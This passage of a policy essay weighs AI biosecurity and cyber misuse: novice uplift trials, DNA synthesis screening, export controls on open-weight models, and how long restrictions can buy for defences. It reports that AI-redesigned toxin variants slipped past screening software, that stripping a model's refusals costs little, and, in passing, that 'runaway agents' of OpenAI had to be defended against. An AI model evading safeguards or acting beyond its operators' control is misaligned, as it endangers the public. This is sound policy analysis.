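In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores translate into laboratory skill. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its published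 genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

The trial mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the trial's five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, but even that difference could be due to chance.

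Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. To get more out of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

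If the estimate of 1.4 is right and the number of attempts stays the same, expected successes rise by 40 percent. That is much smaller than the hundredfold rise in attempts used as an example earlier. The trial could not show whether AI leads more people to make an attempt.

Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so participants didn't have to obtain anything suspicious, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Other features made the work harder. Participants had eight weeks of half-days, while a determined attacker could take longer and practise using the models. Four in ten participants with AI never gave a model an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

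*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models often gave wrong advice, so poor manual skills were not the only reason people failed. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. The models' mistakes matter most for predicting what comes next, because AI developers are working to remove them for everyone, including attackers.

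Lack of practice may also be a weaker obstacle than it looks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues from SecureBio's own laboratory experience that experts count on this obstacle too much, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial provides mixed evidence for this claim. More than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even in a laboratory that someone else had stocked.

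There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and the newer evidence comes from computer-based tasks. A February 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers found that novices with AI consistently outperformed novices with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several tests. The models' refusals apparently did little to hinder them. The earlier laboratory trial shows why such results may not carry over to physical work.

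People who already have skill and money may gain more than novices do. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A larger gain for skilled people would fit the trial. A trained biologist can recognise bad advice and ask a better question, whereas a novice may follow the advice and lose two weeks. People with skill and money are rarer than novices, but they were already more dangerous.

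Mythos 5 is a closed model, but open-weight models can already answer ordinary molecular biology questions well. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which an expert graded several models' answers to a question about removing human DNA from patient samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight, scored 85 percent in their strongest settings, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, and nobody had to remove any refusals from the model first.

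One question with one judge says nothing about dangerous work. It does illustrate how strict refusals can drive legitimate users to open models.

### How companies check DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make it chemically. In synthesis screening, the company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems legitimate, and then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. Synthesis is a good place for a check because it turns a design on a computer into a physical object. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call it a "key choke point" in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

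The industry began screening largely on its own initiative. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, leading companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on common rules for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and alerting the authorities. Companies outside the consortium are free to ignore these rules, which saves them money.

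Gaps of this kind matter more than their size suggests because buyers can seek them out. Suppose nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders and catch 97 percent of the dangerous ones. Screening would stop a buyer who chose a supplier at random 87 percent of the time, but it would never stop one who went to the tenth supplier. That supplier could be abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers and argues that an American system alone would leave customers free to order elsewhere.

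AI may also make the check itself less reliable. Many toxins are proteins, and DNA carries the instructions for making them. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar while keeping its shape, and perhaps its function, much the same. Software that looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences might then miss it.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this danger on a computer, without making any of the proteins. They used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through screening software that DNA companies use, and thousands got through. After the researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, the programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants judged most likely to keep their function. *AI designs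 for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, an NPR report carried by WBHM, notes that the fixed software still missed a small fraction.

This episode resembles the discovery and repair of a software flaw, but the repair had to reach only a limited number of screening programs and DNA companies, whereas a repair to a common program has to reach every hospital that runs it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that enough searching for flaws eventually favours the defender may therefore apply to screening software. It cannot apply to human bodies, because nobody can fix their weaknesses quickly.

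The remaining 3 percent is also less useful to an attacker than a 3 percent chance of breaking into a network. A hacker's program can try again in seconds, while a buyer whose first order looks dangerous may get a visit from the police. A variant that passes the check may also not work. But a buyer loses nothing by trying where suppliers neither refuse nor report suspicious orders.

Proteins with no dangerous relative are a harder problem. Present software screens for known dangerous proteins, so predicting which future synthetic ones would be dangerous is a significant challenge, according to an expert reaction collected by the Science Media Centre. AI can already produce working designs larger than a single protein. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that models from Stanford University and the Arc Institute helped compose complete genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infect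 and kill bacteria. It adds that relatively small models can do such work if trained further on good biological data. Computing costs may therefore be a minor obstacle for this kind of tool, although turning the designs into working viruses still took a laboratory and people who knew how to use it.

### What the law requires

American rules on screening apply through research funding. As ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out, the White House decided in April 2024 that scientists with federal life-sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the screening framework. In May 2025, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

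The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new rules. Federally funded scientists must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, so the system no longer depends on companies' own assurances. Suspicious orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A scientist can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations, which can also count against the whole institution.

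The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory and so let their owners bypass checks at DNA companies. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the American government had encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers. Under the new policy, the machines must block any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

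The policy's biggest gap is that it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also does not take full effect until October 2027, a future administration can change it, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed.

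*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes biologists who see further weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks the minimum length of 50 nucleotides leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require them to. She adds that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, which screening does not cover.

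Congress could close the largest gap by making screening compulsory for every DNA supplier. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. The House has its own bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in a letter calling for compulsory screening. AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that mostly burdens another industry, but major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation for the whole market, which would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

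Europe has moved in the same direction. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for companies in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to adopt them. That would work on large exporters, but a small supplier that doesn't sell to the United States could ignore the rules.

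### How quickly defences can slow an outbreak

If an attacker gets past every check and a disease begins to spread, its speed determines which defences can still help. The table starts with 100 infected people and shows how many infections there would be if nothing slowed the disease.

| Days since the first 100 infections | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
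| 60 | 38,000 | 105 million |
| 100 | 2 million | More than the world's population |

Real outbreaks slow down earlier as people fall ill, stay at home or become immune, but the table gives an idea of how little time defenders might have. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later, in early December. That was very fast for a vaccine, and most of the world waited months longer for doses. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Even at that speed, a disease whose cases doubled every three days could infect most people before the first injection.

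Faster vaccines would still save many lives if other measures slowed the spread in the meantime. According to Hindustan Times, the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, part of a £165 million national initiative, will use AI to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines as well as to prevent misuse.

Wastewater monitoring can give defenders an earlier start. Infected people shed traces of many viruses into sewage, so a laboratory that regularly samples a city's sewage or the waste from arriving aircraft may detect a disease before doctors do. If infections double every three days, detecting the disease a week earlier means responding when there are a fifth as many. The laboratory has to look for unfamiliar genetic material, because a test for known viruses could miss an engineered one. Some diseases also leave little trace in sewage, and an early warning helps only if people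 act on it.

Protective equipment and clean air can work against a disease that nobody has identified yet. A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne particles whatever virus they carry. Filters and certain ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate airborne germs in a room without effort from the people in it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, respirators that halved transmission and cleaner air that halved what was left would reduce that number to 0.75 on average, and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure does much against diseases that spread mainly through food, water or insects.

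These measures differ most in what has to happen before an outbreak:

| Defence | Needed beforehand | If ready | If not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater monitoring | Sampling sites and laboratories | Warning within days or weeks | Months to set up |
| Respirators | Stockpiles near the people who need them | Protection within days | Months of shortage |
| Cleaner air | Filters or lamps installed in buildings | Protection from the first day | Months or years of installation |
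| Vaccines | Research, trial sites and factories | About 100 days, as a goal | About 11 months in 2020 |

The 2020 vaccine time is a record, the 100 days are a target, and the other times are rough estimates. A fast outbreak would be over, or out of control, before most of the defences in the last column arrived. Governments therefore have to pay for them in years without an outbreak. Gronvall, who considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. These would also help against natural pandemics, so the money would be well spent even if no terrorist ever used AI.

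A government that did all of this could make a deliberate pandemic much less deadly, but many people would still die if the disease were severe and spread before anyone noticed it. Prevention therefore matters more than it does in cybersecurity, where a hospital can survive many small failures and learn from them.

### Limiting materials instead of models

Prevention here means restricting access, which Narayanan and Kapoor object to in AI. A fully developed screening system includes approved suppliers, verified customers, a central list of dangerous sequences and machines that block unauthorised jobs. Similar measures in AI policy would be licences, identity checks and models that enforce a central safety policy on their users.

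Narayanan and Kapoor can reject nonproliferation and still consistently support controls on dangerous DNA, because they define nonproliferation as limits on AI capabilities. There are also good reasons to treat dangerous DNA differently from AI models. Very few people need the genes of a smallpox virus, whereas millions use the same language model for harmless work. A DNA supplier can refuse a single order, but a developer that withholds a model's weights withholds them from everyone. Making more DNA also requires a machine and chemicals, while anyone can copy a model file for free.

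Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objections to AI nonproliferation, such as falling costs and the need for international cooperation, also apply to controls on DNA synthesis. Benchtop synthesizers could make screening much harder to enforce. If capable machines became as common as office printers, a government would have to monitor thousands of owners instead of a much smaller number of companies. Bostrom's suggestion of confining DNA synthesis to a few closely watched providers would avoid this problem but concentrate control, which Narayanan and Kapoor dislike in AI. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls screening a "stopgap" until the government has a more comprehensive system.

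How much AI matters depends on how strong these controls are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people try to make a dangerous pathogen. Lack of skill stops 99 percent of them, and controls on materials stop 90 percent of the rest, so one succeeds. If AI allowed 5 percent of the 1,000 to overcome the skill barrier, the controls would have to stop 98 percent of those 50 people to keep the number of successes at one. Without any controls, all 50 would succeed. In reality the two barriers are linked, because someone skilled enough to do the laboratory work is probably also better at getting the materials. That would make the controls less effective against the people with the skill to make a pathogen.

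Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that controls on materials also work against attackers with AI therefore holds only where those controls exist. In late 2026, a privately funded buyer in the United States can still order from a supplier that has no legal duty to screen the order. Such gaps weaken their objection to filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data, because filtering is more valuable while screening is incomplete. It could make a novice's work harder while governments extend screening to every buyer and fill their stockpiles.

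## How much time restrictions on models can buy

The American rules on DNA screening do not take full effect until October 2027, and software maintainers are still working through thousands of flaws that AI has already found. Restrictions on models could give these defenders more time by keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. The delay is likely to last months, or a few years at best, and it will only postpone the harm if defenders do nothing in the meantime. Restrictions work best before a developer publishes the weights.

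### Why publication is the last practical point of control

Few companies can afford to train a leading model. Several governments define the largest models as those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier (400 trillion operations a second and $3 an hour), the computing for a training run of that size costs about $208 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. On the same assumptions, removing the refusals from a finished trillion-parameter model costs about $200, roughly a millionth as much.

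Restricting a model is easier before its weights are published, when a government has to deal with only a handful of companies with offices, lawyers and huge data centres. Afterwards, it has to deal with everyone who has a copy, and any of them can alter it in an afternoon. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Unlike withholding weights, publishing them is a decision a company cannot reverse.

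### What each restriction can stop

Controls on chips mainly affect organisations that want to train large models. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that Chinese developers are still short of computing power, and that their largest training runs have used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ line. But in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which independent measures put within one generation of the American frontier, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The controls may have slowed Moonshot, but they did not keep it far behind. They do even less to stop a criminal who downloads Kimi K3, because he can rent the few chips he needs.

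Security against theft keeps closed weights from criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. It is hard to achieve, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, lists 38 ways someone might steal them. The size of the file is one simple obstacle. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a trillion-parameter model of 1,000 gigabytes in a little over two hours. If the company lets only one megabyte a second leave its servers, the theft takes almost 12 days, and someone may notice. A single theft would undo this protection if the thief published the file. Once an equally capable open model exists, thieves have little reason to steal the closed one.

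A company can also limit who uses a model on its own servers. It can check identities, close accounts or release the model first to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Governments can also impose limits, as the American government did in June 2026 when it required export licences for two Anthropic models. These limits stop people who cannot get the same help elsewhere. They may also slow the developers of open models, who can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

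Restricting a model's publication keeps it from everyone who would have downloaded it, including a hospital that wanted to keep patient records on its own machines. The restriction works until another developer publishes a comparable model.

After a model is published, websites can still take down altered versions and cloud companies can refuse to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Their help matters most with the largest models, because few people own the 16 advanced chips needed to run one and most users would have to rent them. But a company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run. People who have already saved a copy can keep sharing it, and they will need less equipment as developers fit the same ability into smaller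 models. Removing altered models from popular websites would therefore mainly deter casual attackers.

### Whether chips are like uranium

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the most ambitious case for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium, by licensing sales and tracking where the chips are. They also want companies to protect weights from theft and build safeguards into their models. Their strategy combines nonproliferation with deterring rival states and competing with them. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, so it can succeed even if several major powers have the technology.

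That narrower aim makes their case stronger. An engineered pathogen could kill millions after a single release, and defences against it take years to build. Rival governments have cooperated to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading, because none gains from a terrorist group having one. Nuclear controls have been imperfect, but eight decades after the bomb was invented, only nine states have it and no terrorist group does.

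Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and that training keeps getting cheaper. They are right that finished models have no equivalent, since copying a model takes only storage, while every bomb needs its own uranium. The chips used for training are a closer equivalent, because training takes large numbers of them and only a few factories can make them. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb has a physical minimum.

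Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued and chip prices stayed the same, the cost of matching today's $208 million model would fall as follows:

| Years from now | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $208 million |
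| 2 | $26 million |
| 4 | $3.3 million |
| 6 | $0.4 million |

The estimated halving time is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the cost after six years would still be about $6 million. Cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster, but an attacker would also need data and skilled engineers.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. A licensing rule that covers a few rich companies today would have to cover many more organisations within two years to keep the same ability contained. But a criminal group with $400,000 would have to wait about six years to afford to train such a model itself. In practice it waits only months, because a company that can spend far more publishes one. The wait is short largely because companies choose to publish, and governments can influence that choice more easily than they can stop progress in algorithms.

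Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument is that if one developer withholds a model, another will publish one. That is true if at least one capable developer is free and willing to do so. As long as training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, few developers can do it, and many of the leading ones are in China. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of them for a year or two, but would become harder to maintain as the training cost fell towards $26 million.

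### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Epoch combines many test results into one score per model, then measures the time between the first model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it. In an earlier Epoch study, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The gap has probably narrowed since, but some of the difference between the two estimates comes from their different methods.

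An average over many tests is a rough guide to danger, because an open model might match a closed one at mathematics but trail it badly at breaking into networks. Developers can also train models to do well on well-known tests, which would make open models' lag look shorter than it is for real work. Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. If defenders hear about a new ability during that time, they have longer to prepare than the lag between releases suggests.

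The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models lagged further behind in cyber skills, by 6 to 10 months for 2025 releases, though the leading ones had narrowed the gap by July 2026. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, a model that far behind can handle tasks about a quarter to two-fifths as long as the frontier model can. This is a real disadvantage, but a patient attacker can partly make up for it by doing the hardest steps himself.

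The institute's result is more relevant to hospitals and banks than Epoch's general index is, although the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. Neither measure includes what attackers might add to an open model after its release. Together they suggest planning for a lag of several months, and a shorter one for some skills.

The time between a model's announcement and the release of its weights can be short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, so anyone who waited for the announcement before preparing had 11 days.

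### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that passes any one of three tests. ChinaTalk, drawing partly on Epoch's estimates, gives an idea of how many released Chinese models each test would have caught in October:

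| Test | Threshold | Chinese models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | 10²⁶ operations | None known |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Ranking | Global top ten | Unclear |

The computing threshold matches the one in a 2023 American executive order and in a California law. It suits China poorly, because Chinese developers short of chips often build models that use only a small part of their network for each word, and these take less computing to train than their size suggests. The size test covers them, though a developer could avoid it by staying just below 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is the vaguest, since a model could qualify on overall performance, safety, usage or some other measure, and the draft does not say whose ranking counts.

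The draft has separate rules for models trained on sensitive Chinese data, according to the law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, although The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the data and size tests as a joint condition. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists measures aimed directly at cyberattacks. China would ban the export of certain AI tools that write malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, and would require a licence for some tools that find software flaws. The Commerce Ministry warned that "non-state actors" could get hold of such technology, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

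Beijing's stated worry is therefore close to that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, but its draft treats open models leniently. Technology that is already public, for instance through an open release or an academic paper, would be exempt. A company that wants to publish a restricted model would get automatic permission. The ministry told journalists that such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company files, according to answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and online services. Installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company could also get automatic permission to install one on its own overseas servers.

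If a company only has to file a form before publishing a model, the requirement delays attackers by days at most. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute is less sure that the process under China's proposed export controls will be that easy. He told the South China Morning Post that its practical meaning was unclear and that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

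One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting the listed technologies. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media have a reason to make the process look easy, but the releases show that registration did not stop publication. ChinaTalk adds that companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the final rules arrive. The draft could therefore shorten the open-model lag in the short run.

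The consultation closed on 15 November, and China seems not to have published a final list by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies that the registration duty already applies to them, while the promised easing depends on the final rules.

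Registration matters more for what Beijing could do later. It gives the ministry a record of planned exports and a step at which officials could start refusing permission. If they did, open models could fall further behind closed ones, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Other developers might eventually replace those models. Nvidia, for example, has formed a coalition with Mistral AI and others to build open frontier models.

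### The American dispute over Chinese open models

American export rules have so far exempted open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but not open ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reason for the exemption, that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The paper also cites the First Amendment, because American courts have treated computer code as protected speech. The Trump administration began to withdraw the whole rule in May 2025.

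Kimi K3 reopened the question. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build it, and the administration considered sanctions. On 24 July 2026, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which limits their access to American technology. China's government first responded directly three days later, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Replying to a separate American advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use and accused Washington of double standards (translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*). In mid-October, The Straits Times still described American sanctions as a possibility.

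Sanctions of this kind could make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next model, or persuade it not to publish one. They cannot remove Kimi K3 from the computers of people who have downloaded it. A "kill switch" like the one some American lawmakers had proposed by late July 2026 could do so only if everyone with a copy left the switch in place.

American companies quickly organised against limits. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about 20 other organisations published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories.

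The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. That week, for example, Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open model to defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*.

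Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and startups save money when they don't have to pay for a closed model. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. Both publish some open models, and the letter supports legal action against unlawful copying of closed ones. Anthropic, whose models are closed, was not on the August list.

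These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the Hugging Face case is evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders. The letter is weaker on rare catastrophes. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but waiting for an engineered pandemic to demonstrate harm would mean allowing the disaster that the protections were meant to prevent.

### Adaptation buffers and the exposed period

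Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, proposes using delay to prepare for dangerous capabilities rather than trying to keep them scarce forever. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she points out that reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive, while matching an existing capability gets cheaper. The first model with a dangerous capability therefore serves as a warning, and Toner wants governments to build defences during the adaptation buffer, the period before that capability becomes widely available. Containing it indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls as it became cheaper.

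How long people remain exposed depends on how quickly they can put those defences in place:

*exposed period = time to deploy defences − (open-model lag + delay from restrictions)*

If defenders start when the capability first appears, the formula gives these results in months:

| Time to deploy defences | Open-model lag | Delay from restrictions | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
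| 18 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Restricting a model for six months protects people as much as deploying the defences six months sooner. A government can do both, and in this example it would need to, because neither alone comes close to closing the 14-month gap. If attackers caused one serious incident a month during that gap, six months of restriction would prevent six of the 14 incidents.

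The formula simplifies a good deal. Defences usually arrive gradually, so hospitals that finish after nine months are safe from many attacks while others are still working. Defenders may also start late because nobody has noticed what a model can do, and a three-month delay in noticing makes the exposed period three months longer. But they can also start before the capability exists. For example, a government that has already stockpiled respirators needs no buffer time for that step.

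Delay also matters less where defenders are quick. For browsers that update themselves, a lag of a few months may be enough. The first American framework for DNA screening dates from April 2024, and its replacement will take full effect 42 months later. If a government started from nothing and took equally long, a four-month lag would leave it exposed for 38 months, and adding six months of restriction would still leave 32. Those six months could be well worth having if the harm would be catastrophic, but introducing screening faster could gain much more time.

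### Whether defenders would use the time

The formula assumes that defenders work at full speed throughout. If they start only when an open model appears, they remain exposed for the full 18 months, and the restriction only delays that exposure. If they work at half speed during the buffer, six extra months of restriction shorten the exposed period by only three months.

Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, which helped them find thousands of serious flaws. But part of this head start was wasted, since most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November. A longer head start would have been more useful if somebody had paid maintainers to fix the flaws.

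The American government ran 15 months past the deadline for new screening rules in biology. Nobody knows whether officials would have moved faster if a more dangerous open model had been available, but the delay shows that governments do not automatically use the time they have.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions make this worse, because a country that feels protected by scarcity puts off other defences. This is plausible, since a minister who has just kept a dangerous model off the market can easily tell a hospital asking for money that the problem is under control. But a restriction can also prompt people to strengthen their defences. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, software companies had a concrete reason to look for flaws they might otherwise have left for later. Neither effect seems to have been measured, and which is larger probably depends on whether people expect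 the restriction to last.

A government could announce from the start when a restriction will end, and publish what defenders have to finish by then. For example, it could pay for patching in hospitals that have no security staff, and report every month how many are ready. A fixed end date would discourage officials from treating the restriction as a permanent solution, but it might arrive before the hospitals were ready.

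Restrictions can also slow defenders down. If a rule that delays open models by six months also keeps security teams from using them, and this makes their work take two months longer, people gain only four months. If the work takes eight months longer, the restriction leaves people exposed for two months more than no restriction would. Giving defenders early access to the restricted model avoids much of this loss, but only for those the developer or the government approves.

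## Whether restricting access concentrates power

Restricting a model gives someone the power to decide which defenders may still use it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation concentrates power because restrictions weaken competition between AI suppliers, make many systems depend on the same model, confine safety research to a few companies, and give officials discretion over who may use AI. The evidence is strongest for the last claim, because an American order in June 2026 shut off two leading models for more than two weeks. But making weights freely available does not redistribute the chips needed to run them, and a disaster could lead governments to take much greater powers than a licensing rule would give them.

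### Competition between suppliers

When weights are public, any company with suitable computers can host the model and sell access to it. Customers who dislike one host's price can get the same model from another. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Developers of closed models also compete, but their models differ, so a hospital that switches from one to another has to retest its whole system.

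Open models have won many customers this way. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report on traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many competing models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of that traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Their share is probably lower elsewhere, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models.

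It is harder to say how much open weights have lowered prices. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures in *The Open Weight Paradox*, but better chips and algorithms account for part of that fall. A ban on new open-weight models would probably raise prices by an unknown amount, though several closed developers could still compete with one another.

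### Dependence on one model

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many hospitals and banks depend on one model, they share its flaws. Those institutions also all lose the model if someone withdraws it.

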